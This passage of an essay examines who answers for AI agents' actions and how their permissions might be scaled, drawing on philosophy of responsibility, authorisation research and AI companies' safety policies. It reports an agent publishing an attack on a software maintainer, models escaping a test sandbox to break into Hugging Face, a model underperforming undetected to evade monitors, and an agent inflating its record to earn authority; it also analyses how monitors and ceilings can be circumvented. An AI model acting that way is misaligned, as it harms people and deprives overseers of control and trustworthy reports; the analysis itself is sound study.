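Compensation also doesn't give the relatives of the dead the explanation that Sparrow thought they were owed. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener asks who owes an explanation when nobody was careless, starting with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If he told the parents that it was just bad luck and nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt. Kiener concludes that the driver is *strictly* answerable. On this view, a person must answer for a harm, even if she was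 not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who has good reason to take her children to the beach today, but can't, still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or apologising. Likewise, the driver's duty not to hit people still requires something of him after he has hit someone, and a central part of that is giving the victim's parents an account. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

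Strict answerability is less harsh than strict liability. A driver who shows that he took care has answered for the harm and can't fairly be blamed, whereas under strict liability he would still have to pay. But strict answerability applies to a great many people. If the purchasing agent wrongly drops a small supplier, the purchasing manager may be answerable, and so may the engineers who built the model, the people who tested it and the designers of the screen on which the manager set the agent's limit. Each is answerable for the whole harm. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. But nobody could call all these people to account, and picking out one would be arbitrary and unjust.

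One solution is for somebody to volunteer to answer for the agent. Kiener argues that people can take on answerability simply by declaring that they do, much as a promise creates a duty because the speaker intends it to. This is more modest than the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens wanted commanders to sign. A declaration can't make an officer blameworthy, because she is already to blame if she did wrong, and blame is unfitting if she didn't. But she can take on a duty to explain, apologise and help prevent a repetition. She can do this before or after the harm, provided she had some part in building or using the system, since an apology from a complete stranger would be no use to the victim.

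Kiener argues that someone who volunteers to take responsibility for a harm was already answerable for it, along with everyone else who contributed. Her declaration doesn't create that responsibility, but only lets the victim turn to her without treating her unjustly.

This suggests a rule that the company may not raise the purchasing agent to level 4 until a named person has accepted answerability for it. The rule would address the worry that nobody might volunteer. It would not help the company choose a limit, because Kiener treats answerability as something a person either has or lacks, though a bigger contribution to the harm can strengthen that person's duty to answer.

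The rule is also too easy to satisfy. Kiener thinks it can be enough for the lorry driver to say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Grieving parents may need to hear that. But a company could give an agent any freedom it liked and have a manager say the same thing after each disaster. To justify a permission, the answer has to include enough information for someone to judge whether granting the permission was reasonable.

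### The moral crumple zone

Another complaint is that such rules only supply someone to blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, and so protects the technology.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators switched off backup pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and over a third of the core melted. Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. The operators did make mistakes, but other people had made those mistakes likely. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Filters in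 the pipes had also been clogging for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix them.

Kiener distinguishes answering for an agent from being blamed for what it does, but journalists and employers may not. A manager who has signed a declaration is the easiest person to find after an accident, and if she had to sign to keep her job, she did not really volunteer. The complaint is therefore serious for any scheme whose condition can be met just by signing a form.

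Elish's argument has less force against making the company pay, because it concerns people who had little control, whereas the company chose the agent, set its limit and kept the savings. Still, one company can be a crumple zone for another. If a small firm uses a vendor's agent and the vendor's terms disclaim all liability, the firm may have to pay for a fault in a model that it can't inspect. California's statute at least lets the firm bring evidence of the vendor's share of the fault.

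Elish's complaint suggests comparing what a person has to answer for with what she could have changed. It is fair to ask the purchasing manager why she left the agent's limit at £50,000 if she could read its records, lower the limit and stop the agent. But if the finance director set the limit and the vendor changed the model the night before, asking the manager to account for 400 chairs only shields the director and the vendor from blame.

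### When a principal can really answer

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, co-written by Kiener, examines in more detail what control requires. It describes an agent that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. The agent turns down meetings, and each refusal is sensible because the slot is taken or the request came late. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would have objected if she had seen the pattern, but approving each message separately would not have revealed it and would have defeated the point of having an agent.

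The proposed remedy is for her to write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations should guide it and when it must hand a decision back. Afterwards she reads its record against these instructions and revises them. This works only if the software meets three conditions:

- She can express her instructions as reasons that allow for exceptions, and not only as fixed rules.
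- She can read the agent's record well enough to see patterns across many actions.
- Her revisions reliably change what the agent does next.

These conditions help to settle who should answer. If the leader wrote careless instructions or never read the record, she is at fault. If she wrote careful instructions and read the record, but the software didn't follow her instructions, the vendor has to answer. If everything worked and harm happened anyway, she still has to explain what happened but doesn't have to apologize for negligence. If the software can't meet the conditions for a high-risk task, nobody should use it for that task until it can. The paper also warns of "oversight theatre", in which people keep tidy instructions and inspection records that change nothing.

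This is the most useful version of the principal's duty, because an outsider could check whether she can fulfil it. But it covers only a single human principal and deliberately leaves out institutions. At a company, one person may set the purchasing agent's limit while another department keeps the logs and the vendor controls the model, so nobody has all three abilities.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, call one form of this "nominal responsibility", where someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. They drew on 15 research papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to write 20 questions for identifying where accountability is likely to fail. Some failures have ordinary remedies, such as deciding which employee is in charge, while others need new laws or different commercial incentives. They argue that a few have no remedy because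 an AI system can't experience punishment or remorse. In those cases people can only move the liability to a human, whether or not that human was at fault, or restrict where the system is used.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Their test case began in February 2026, when an AI agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. After the project rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free agent program that people install on their own computers, and it had a human-sounding name, a blog and accounts on GitHub and X. According to Nguyen and colleagues, nobody could identify its operator for more than a week. The agent posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the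 online comments took the agent's side.

Nguyen and colleagues found signs of 17 of their 20 conditions here. The count is less informative than it seems, because they chose the most autonomous publicly documented system they knew of, and because some of the questions, such as whether the system has the characteristics of a natural person, would get the same answer for any software. The more important finding is that the agent was the only visible party, so people who wanted an explanation had nobody else to ask.

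California's rule wouldn't have helped Shambaugh that week, because he couldn't find the operator to sue. OpenClaw's licence also disclaims liability. An untraceable operator is in much the same position as Shavell's firm. Even if the firm could pay the full £1 million, with a 40% chance of being traced the precaution would save it £4,000 instead of £10,000, and skipping it would again be cheaper.

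Accountability was possible here because a human operator existed and could have stopped the agent. It failed because people had no link from the agent's accounts to that person. Registration could supply one, but getting people to register is difficult. An operator who wants to stay hidden won't refuse permission to his own agent, so the sites that host its posts and code would have to refuse it.

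### A principal that does not notice

A principal that openly uses an agent may still fail to answer for it. Suppose the purchasing agent fills in a form on a safety regulator's website and wrongly reports a supplier for selling dangerous machine parts.

The company can pay for any damage. But if its staff don't read the agent's records for two months, nobody withdraws the report in that time. The supplier doesn't know where the report came from, so it has no reason to ask the company about it. A principal is answerable in practice only if it also notices what its agent has done and tells the people affected.

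After finding the mistake, the company could answer for it partly by restricting what the agent may do, for example by allowing it to visit only approved suppliers' websites. An accountability-based scheme would recommend this restriction, but it would come after the harm, and the company would choose it itself.

### From an act to a person

To find someone who can answer, Shambaugh and the supplier would both need a chain of authorisation, a record that leads from an agent's act to the person who allowed it. For an order of £30,000, the purchasing company's chain might run as follows:

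1. The bank's record shows which login placed the order.
2. The login belongs to one agent, running a known version of the model.
3. The agent had a limit of £50,000 on that date.
4. The purchasing manager set that limit in March.
5. The company had authorised her to set limits up to that amount.

A supplier with a complaint could follow this chain to the manager, and an auditor could check whether the manager had exceeded her own authority. If the record stopped at step 2, the supplier could find out which software had dropped her but not who had decided to trust it.

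Chains become harder to follow when agents delegate. Nguyen and colleagues warn that no one may end up accountable if agents keep creating further agents. Suppose the purchasing agent has a £500 limit and asks ten other agents to spend £500 each on the same job. Each order is within the limit, but together they come to £5,000. The company can prevent this by applying the limit to total spending under the original authorisation, so that an agent can only pass on part of the permission it was given. If the purchasing agent hires another company's agent, for example to arrange delivery, the chain should also record which company answers for the hired agent.

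If the purchasing manager leaves in June and nobody takes over her role, even a complete record can lead to someone who can no longer read the logs or stop the agent. The company should then move the agent down to level 2, where staff approve each order, until someone who can do both accepts responsibility for it.

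## Whether answerability can supply a scale

Once someone who can read the purchasing agent's logs and stop it has accepted responsibility for it, the company has a reason to let it buy some things alone. If answerability is also to settle *how much* the agent may buy, three further claims have to be true:

1. Answerability comes in degrees.
2. People can measure the degree an agent has.
3. The degree they measured still applies to what the agent does next.

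### Degrees of responsibility

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, argue from cases like the following that responsibility comes in degrees. Two friends each promise to collect someone from the airport, and neither turns up. Marcia has been suffering from depression and can't get off the couch. Thomas remembers his promise but prefers to watch a favourite film. Both are responsible, but Thomas deserves more blame.

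They build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a responsible person must meet two conditions. She must be *receptive* to reasons, which means recognising them in a pattern that others can understand. She must also be *reactive* to them, which means that in at least one possible situation she would act on a good enough reason. Marcia and Thomas both meet these conditions, because either would have got up for a million dollars or if the apartment had caught fire. Coates and Swenson add that a person is more reactive, and so more responsible, if a smaller change in the situation would have led her to act. A duller film might have got Thomas up, whereas Marcia would have needed something like the fire.

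Receptivity varies too. Suppose a 14-year-old and a 37-year-old rob different shops, and each would have walked away if they had known about the security cameras. They react equally well to that reason, but Coates and Swenson think the teenager is less responsible because she appreciates moral reasons less fully and applies them less consistently.

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, objects that even very fine measures of responsiveness are incomplete, because blame also depends on how hard it was to do the right thing and how much the person would have had to sacrifice. Hartford (2022) holds that difficulty lessens blame only to the extent that it casts doubt on whether the person cared too little. The dispute may not matter much for software, since it is unclear that an AI agent makes an effort or gives anything up when it picks the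 more expensive supplier.

A bigger problem is that these are degrees of blame. Marcia deserves less blame than Thomas, but she is just as able to answer for what she did, since she can truthfully say why she didn't come. People don't use degrees of blame to decide whom to trust, either. Thomas is more responsible than Marcia for the missed journey, but that is no reason to trust him with the next one.

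Basing permission on the underlying capacity to recognise reasons and act on them would be more sensible. A buyer who notices more of what matters can handle a wider range of purchases. The first claim is true of this capacity, but people can still base yes-or-no decisions on something that comes in degrees. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, point out that criminal courts do this when they find defendants guilty or not guilty. *Partial Responsibility and Excuse* (2018) compares the American version of this practice with the three-way system of some European courts. Brink and Nelkin would like verdicts to reflect partial responsibility, but accept that practical reasons may count against having endless grades of guilt. A company with five permission levels would similarly have to explain why it had five and not two or fifty.

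### Measuring responsiveness

Coates and Swenson offer no formula for how much a situation would have to change, and think people have to judge the similarity of two situations as a whole. One more blade of grass on a lawn hardly makes a situation different, but a brief suspension of gravity does, even if everything else stays the same. Such judgments are too imprecise for setting a spending limit, though they are good enough for deciding how angry to be with Thomas.

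A company can rerun its agent on the same decision, which nobody can do with Marcia's afternoon. Staff could have the agent choose between the two suppliers of machine parts 100 times at each of several prices, always including the report of forced labour at the cheaper one. They might find that it avoids the cheaper supplier in 95 runs when doing so costs 5% more, in 60 when it costs 20% more, and in 10 when it costs 40% more. That would measure how reactive the agent is to this reason. By varying the abuse in the report, they could also measure how receptive it is.

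Combining the results is harder. One agent might recognise 90% of the abuses but act on only half of those, while another recognises 50% and acts on 90% of those. Each would avoid 45% of the bad suppliers. The first agent can explain what was wrong with many of the suppliers it chose anyway, while the second is better at acting on what it knows. Neither is more answerable overall unless somebody decides how much each ability counts. The company would also have to measure whether the agents' explanations are true.

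Brink and Nelkin add the complication that how much capacity a person needs may depend on the situation. A person needs less of it to be culpable for an unprovoked assault, which is plainly wrong, than for an act that is less clearly wrong or is committed under pressure. They also suggest that adolescents may deserve more leniency for what they do in groups, because they are worse at resisting peer pressure. Similarly, a purchasing agent might respond well to reasons when it compares paper prices, but badly when another company's sales agent presses it to decide quickly.

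The second claim is therefore only partly true. The company can measure particular kinds of responsiveness in particular kinds of task, but these measurements don't yield a single quantity that it could convert into a spending limit.

### Treating someone as responsible to make them so

Another argument for a scale doesn't need such a quantity. Parents who leave a 15-year-old in charge of the house for a weekend may tell her that they will hold her responsible for it, although they doubt that she is quite ready. Pettit and the philosopher Victoria McGeer think this can make sense, because treating someone as responsible can help her to become so. The argument runs roughly as follows:

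1. The girl is not yet fully fit to be held responsible, but she is sensitive to what other people expect of her.
2. By treating her as responsible, her parents show her that they expect her to act on good reasons and believe she can.
3. She wants to live up to this, so she pays more attention to those reasons and gets better at acting on them.
4. Her parents therefore have a reason to treat her as responsible, and to give her some freedom, before she is fully fit for it.

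McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, sets out the theory behind this. McGeer argues that reactions such as resentment and gratitude help to develop, and then maintain, the capacities that make someone responsible. This differs from the view that being responsible is like being fashionable, a status that depends on people's shared norms, and from the view that it is like being red, a feature that people's reactions detect but do not create. Adults, like children, need the support of these reactions. A buyer who knows that colleagues will ask about his choices may keep noticing things that he would stop noticing if nobody asked.

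This argument gives the company a reason to prefer one level to another, which Sparrow's condition could not. The right amount of freedom is a little more than the agent can already handle, because that is how it learns to handle more. A girl whose parents never leave her in charge of anything doesn't learn this way, but if they give her far too much responsibility, her mistakes harm other people as she learns.

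But people don't do this with everyone. They usually wait until a child shows some signs of moral reasoning, and they don't hold a baby responsible for the house in the hope that it will grow into the role. The parents also remain responsible in the meantime, so if the girl floods the bathroom, they will pay for the damage to the neighbour's ceiling.

### How trainee doctors earn independence

Hospitals use a more formal version of this arrangement. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, developed a widely used scale for deciding how much a trainee may do:

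1. She watches.
2. She does the task with a supervisor in the room.
3. She does it alone, with a supervisor who can come quickly.
4. She does it without supervision.
5. She supervises others.

The levels apply to particular activities, not to the trainee as a whole. She might be at level 4 for treating pneumonia and at level 2 for inserting a chest drain. Her supervisors consider her skill, honesty and conscientiousness, and whether she knows when to ask for help. While she learns, a supervisor answers for the decision to let her act.

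The company could copy much of this by setting separate levels for buying stationery and signing contracts, and by checking whether the agent stops when it is unsure. The trainee moves up because her supervisors predict that she will treat patients safely and call them if she can't. Her ability to answer contributes to that prediction, because a trainee who hides her mistakes is dangerous even if she makes few of them. But the scale doesn't come from the supervisor's answerability, since the supervisor answers for the trainee at both level 2 and level 3.

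The scale also ends differently for doctors and AI agents. By the time a doctor works alone, she can answer to patients and regulators herself, and has a licence to lose. She takes over responsibility from her supervisor, as a learner driver does when she passes her test. An agent's company would still answer for it at the top level.

### What an AI agent would need in order to learn responsibility

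For the developmental argument to hold for software, people's expectations would have to change the agent, and the change would have to last. A language model can respond to criticism within a conversation, but the conversation doesn't normally alter the model. Saving the criticism in a file has the same weakness as saving the agent's promises in one. Retraining changes the model itself, but the vendor usually does it, and may be responding to thousands of other customers.

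The agent would also have to learn the right lesson. *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (Gogoshin, 2023) discusses McGeer's claim that, to be sensitive to moral reasons, people need only be open to the influence of others' reactions and experience them as moral appeals. Many chatbots apologise as soon as a user sounds annoyed, but an agent can respond to anger without responding to the reason for it. Suppose a campaigner complains that one of the company's suppliers confiscates its workers' passports. If the agent apologises and drops that supplier, it may only have learned to end complaints. If it then starts checking how other suppliers treat their workers, even when nobody is watching, it has learned to respond to the mistreatment behind the complaint.

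There is a particular risk that systems trained on people's approval will behave well only where they expect scrutiny, just as a child who only wants praise may tidy only the rooms her parents will see. The company could test for this by secretly checking orders that the agent has no reason to expect anyone to question. This would measure the result of the agent's moral education, so the company would not just be assuming that more freedom had improved it.

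The AI company Anthropic makes a related promise in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. It says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as research and infrastructure allow people to trust Claude's judgement in more situations. For now, it wants Claude to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

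This is closer to the hospital's approach than to the parents', since trust has to come before freedom. The constitution resembles McGeer's view in another respect. It explains to Claude why it should act in certain ways instead of only listing rules, so people's expectations of the model, and their reasons for them, help to form Claude. But the constitution doesn't say how much trust would justify how much autonomy.

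### A trust score

Some researchers have tried to put numbers on this relationship. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a policy that raises and lowers an agent's authority while it runs. The policy takes three readings between 0 and 1, for trust in the agent, the stability of its operation and the risk of its current situation, and combines them:

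*score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk*

An agent with readings of 0.8 for trust, 0.7 for stability and 0.5 for risk has a score of 0.40 + 0.21 − 0.10 = 0.51. The policy has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The score is above three of these boundaries, so it corresponds to level 3.

The result is less precise than it looks because it depends on weights that Shihab and colleagues describe as design values and have not calibrated against any outcome. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 instead, the same agent would score 0.32 + 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.38 and drop to level 2. Because the formula adds the readings together, high trust can also offset high risk. Under the original weights, an agent with maximum trust, stability and risk would score 0.6 and still reach level 3.

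The policy raises an agent's authority by one level only after three readings in a row exceed the next boundary by at least 0.05. Moving from level 4 to level 5 would therefore require readings of at least 0.85, but the highest possible score is 0.8, so no agent can earn the highest level.

The policy lowers authority at once if the score drops by more than 0.10 between two readings. In 100 simulated histories with a sudden fall in the readings, it restricted the agent immediately, while a policy that was equally cautious about raising and lowering authority took two intervals longer. But nothing else can lower an agent's level. If the score fell from 0.70 to 0.07 in seven steps of 0.09, the agent would stay at level 4, although a score of 0.07 corresponds to level 0. When Shihab and colleagues spread the fall in the readings over 5 to 20 intervals, the policy left the agent with more authority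 than its score supported for an average of 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals they examined, compared with about 10 under the other policy.

A designer could fix these faults by changing the rules, but what the score would then justify is less clear. Shihab and colleagues attach no concrete permissions to their levels and leave that decision to whoever deploys the agent, so Level 3 could mean a limit of £500 or £50,000. They were studying how the policy behaves, so they simulated the trust readings instead of estimating them from any agent's conduct. A company would have to decide what "trust" measured. None of the three readings has to reflect whether the agent can give true reasons for what it does, so an agent could reach a high level without being answerable.

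### Earned authority under a fixed ceiling

Even a well-designed score might be out of date, because an agent can change after it is scored. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who authorises a coding agent to find out why a test failed. The agent later saves some untrusted text as a permanent rule, replaces a local tool with one that uses the network, and hands the next stage of the work to another agent. If the original authorisation remains in force, the altered system has the powers that the user gave to the original agent.

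For Zhang and Zhang, the agent is the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and other software, so it can change even when the model doesn't. The purpose of an authorisation can also lapse when nothing about the agent has changed. If a coding agent finishes testing a program and begins releasing it to the public, it is the same software doing something with much larger consequences. Some of the changes they list would affect the purchasing agent as follows:

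| What changes | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's control system | The vendor replaces the model overnight | Test the agent again, and continue only if the authorisation allows this kind of change |
| Its tools or access | It gains a login for a new marketplace | Work out again what it may do, or ask for a new authorisation |
| Delegation | It hires another agent to negotiate | Give the hired agent less authority, for that job only |
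| The stage of the task | It stops comparing bids and starts signing contracts | Require a separate permission for the new stage |

Their solution is to fix three things when a user authorises an agent. The *ceiling* contains every effect the agent could ever have under this authorisation. The *active authority* is the part of the ceiling the agent may use now. The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change under which the authorisation remains in force. Any other kind of change suspends the authorisation before the agent's next protected act, however small that act is.

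While the authorisation lasts, the system can reduce active authority freely, but can increase it only if the agent meets conditions that the user set in advance. It then applies one more rule:

*active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling*

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what appears in both the proposal and the ceiling. Suppose the company sets a ceiling of £50,000 per order and starts the agent at £500. If the agent does so well that the system proposes £80,000, the agent gets £50,000. If the system proposes a new power to sign contracts, and the ceiling doesn't include contracts, the agent doesn't get that power.

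Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent can't take its protected effects beyond the ceiling. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- A monitor checks every act that could have a protected effect.
- What an act really does never goes beyond what the monitor understood the agent to be requesting.
- All active authority, including any that the agent delegates, stays within a ceiling that a user issued.
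- The agent can't control the monitor.

In the proof, the real effects of an act fall within the requested effects, which fall within the active authority, which falls within the ceiling. A more detailed version derives the third assumption from the rule about ceilings and limits on delegation. The hard part is making these assumptions true. If the purchasing agent requests a £30,000 machine and the supplier's terms add a five-year maintenance contract, the order has effects the monitor didn't approve. If the agent can also order through an employee's account that the monitor doesn't cover, the ceiling doesn't apply to those orders.

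The theorem also covers only the ceiling. It doesn't show that the agent is still suitable or that it is doing what the user wants. An agent with a £50,000 limit could spend all of it on chairs the user didn't want, and the theorem would still hold.

### Why the agent's own evidence cannot raise the ceiling

Test results, error rates and records of past work often come from the same session whose authority they could increase. An agent seeking a higher limit might improve its record by splitting one difficult purchase into forty easy ones. Zhang and Zhang allow such evidence to affect how much authority is active below the ceiling, because it may be a useful sign of reliability. But if the agent can produce all the evidence the system requires, the ceiling is the only guarantee against a hostile agent. A stricter guarantee would require something the agent can't supply, such as an independent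 evaluator's judgement or a new signature from a person.

The purchasing manager can still raise the ceiling by issuing a new authorisation, and might do so because the agent's record impressed her, but the increase is then a decision she made and can later explain. This fits well with the idea that someone must answer for an agent's permissions. However, she can't use the model to work out where the ceiling should be. It keeps the agent within whatever limit she chooses, whether £50,000 or £5 million.

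Under the transition envelope, she must also decide which model updates suspend the authorisation. If every update does, and the vendor updates the model every month, the agent never builds up a long record. If no update does, the record may be mostly about earlier models. She could reduce this problem by giving the new model a sample of old purchasing decisions and comparing its choices with its predecessor's. If they matched, she could reasonably give some weight to the old record, though only for the kinds of purchase in the sample.

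The third claim is therefore true only under conditions that somebody has to check. A human buyer changes too, but rarely overnight, and his employer doesn't have to check each morning whether he is still the person who did well the day before.

### What a good record shows

Suppose the purchasing agent has placed 1,000 orders without a complaint. This is evidence that it is reliable, at least for similar orders, but it may not show that the agent responds to reasons. An agent that takes the lowest bid from a list of approved suppliers could have the same record as one that weighs every consideration, as long as the lowest bid was always acceptable. The two would act differently only if the lowest bid became unacceptable, for example because inspectors reported forced labour at that supplier.

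A record could show answerability, but only if staff had questioned the agent about some of its choices and checked its answers against outside logs and reruns. If reruns supported the agent's explanation in 48 of 50 cases, that would be good evidence that it can usually answer for orders like those.

It is less clear that this should earn the agent a higher limit. One agent might make mistakes in 2% of its orders but explain them accurately, while another makes mistakes in 1% but gives explanations that staff can't rely on. For printer paper, the company might prefer the first agent, because staff can return the wrong paper and use the explanation to prevent the next mistake. Over time, the first agent might even become more reliable than the second.

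For a contract that could ruin the company, an accurate explanation afterward is much less useful. The company would care more about how likely the mistake was and whether it could get out of the contract. An agent's answerability is therefore most useful for purchases that the company can reverse and learn from, and a high limit needs the least justification for those purchases.

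## Permission based on capability

A company could set its purchasing agent's permissions by how well it buys things, rather than by whether it can answer for its orders. Staff can test that skill without deciding whether software has reasons of its own. But people use capability to set permissions in two opposite ways. Under a *competence licence*, an agent gets more permission as it becomes more skilled, just as a learner may drive alone after passing a driving test. Under a *danger threshold*, an agent gets tighter limits once it becomes able to do serious harm, just as laboratories need stricter containment for deadlier germs.

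The same test result can be a reason both to give an agent a task and to restrict access to it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, found two previously unknown security flaws during testing and combined them. A bank that wanted an agent to look for weaknesses in its own systems would consider this an excellent qualification, but OpenAI treated such abilities as a reason to restrict who could use them.

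An agent's skill can be a reason to give it more permissions or fewer. A skilled agent makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if somebody uses it for an attack or if it does something nobody authorised.

### What skill can earn

The case for a competence licence is that checking a good agent wastes time. Suppose it costs £5 of staff time to check an order, a check catches every mistake, and a mistake wastes the full value of the order. If the agent gets 1% of its orders wrong, checking a £500 order saves £5 on average, which only just covers the cost. The company should check orders above £500 and let the agent place smaller ones alone. In general:

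*largest order to leave unchecked = cost of a check ÷ error rate*

If the agent's error rate fell to 0.1%, the limit would rise to £5,000. We could not derive such a figure from answerability. But the limit should also depend on how much a mistake would cost, not just on the agent's skill. If a wrong part could stop production for a week, a mistake would cost far more than the part, and the same agent should have a lower limit.

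The company also has to know the error rate. By a common rule of thumb in statistics, an agent that makes no mistakes in *n* trials could plausibly have a true error rate as high as 3 ÷ *n*. If the purchasing agent got its first 1,000 orders right, its error rate could therefore be as high as 0.3%, which would support a limit of about £1,700. A £50,000 limit would require an error rate of 0.01%, and the agent would need to complete about 30,000 orders without a mistake to establish that. Those orders would also have to be similar to the £50,000 ones, so a record of buying only stationery would not be enough.

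### Capability levels and allowed autonomy levels

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil use a system's capability to set only an upper limit on its permission, which they call "allowed autonomy". They rate capability from C1 to C5, and each rating has a corresponding maximum level of allowed autonomy, from A1 to A5.

| Capability | What the system can do | Highest allowed autonomy | What it may do at that level |
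|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Recognise patterns or return a result when called | A1 | Carry out a single task when a person starts it |
| C2 | Reason well enough to advise people | A2 | Make recommendations, while people take all the actions |
| C3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | A3 | Carry out several steps under supervision, if people approve them or can reverse or limit their effects |
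| C4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
| C5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | A5 | Make and carry out decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

The A levels describe how much people still do, as Feng and colleagues' user roles did, but Zheng and colleagues add a procedure for choosing between them:

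1. Reviewers rate what the system can do, which fixes the highest A level open to it.
2. They ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider a lower level.
3. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company has to redesign the system before using it.

The system's level also may not exceed the accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept.

ExxonMobil uses one system to find and repair gaps in a data platform that receives live readings from drilling sensors. When a user asks for a repair, a supervising agent divides the work among specialised agents, which locate a gap, read the logs to find its cause and start a job to fill in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate each specialised agent C3 but the whole system C4, because it can break a goal into steps and coordinate them. They run it at A3, one level below what its skill would allow,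 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. A person watches the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them.

Another of the rated systems advises oilfield engineers, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but runs at A2, so it only makes recommendations. If an engineer installs equipment of the wrong size down a well, nobody can undo the mistake.

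The more capable of these systems has more permission, but the reasons Zheng and colleagues give for the difference are mostly about harm. Staff can check the data system's findings against known facts and reverse its repairs, but they can do neither reliably with the oilfield advice. Zheng and colleagues also say that the company could run the data system at A2 and later return it to A3 without rating its capability again. Capability rules out the levels that a system is too weak for, and the company chooses among the rest on other grounds.

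The capability levels also describe the kind of work a system can do more than how often it makes mistakes. Two purchasing agents could both be at C4 even if one made ten times as many mistakes as the other. To use the £5 calculation, a company would have to measure the agents' error rates as well as their capability levels.

The limit based on accountability has a different weakness, because it depends on what the organisation is *prepared* to accept. Shavell's firm with £100,000 in assets might accept accountability for £1 million of harm because it could not pay for most of it. For this limit to protect anyone else, somebody would have to check how much harm the organisation could actually compensate for.

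### Danger thresholds at AI companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly and monitored its work. Before staff could use it, OpenAI also required it to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend.

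OpenAI then released Astra, calling it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. So a model that crosses a danger threshold doesn't necessarily have less permission than a weaker one, but its developer must first provide more protection.

This protection has to grow with capability. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test, and Axios reports that OpenAI believes they would have prevented the break-in. Still, a £500 limit restrains a weak purchasing agent partly because the agent couldn't get round the payment system if it tried. A more capable agent might be able to, so the company using it would need a stronger payment system to enforce the same limit.

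People can also apply a danger threshold before they have proof that a model has crossed it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI tightened its precautions in August because it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical abilities. OpenAI confirmed the critical rating only in September. Anthropic has gone further. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress, which applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones.

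A competence licence couldn't rest on a prediction, since an examiner doesn't license a learner because she will probably drive well next year. It is reasonable to treat safeguards differently, because developers need time to build them and they may be useless if they arrive after the danger. If a licence comes late, the company usually loses only some convenience.

The two uses of capability also need different tests. An examiner who grants licences should worry about overestimating an agent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares AI developers' policies, lists the opposite aim of not underestimating what a model can do. An agent that wanted more freedom would have a reason to appear more capable in the first kind of test and less capable in the second. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed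 it to evade their monitors. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra would underperform deliberately unprompted.

Thresholds can also become outdated. OpenAI described its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

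### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides work with a model into three stages, which are research, use by staff and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

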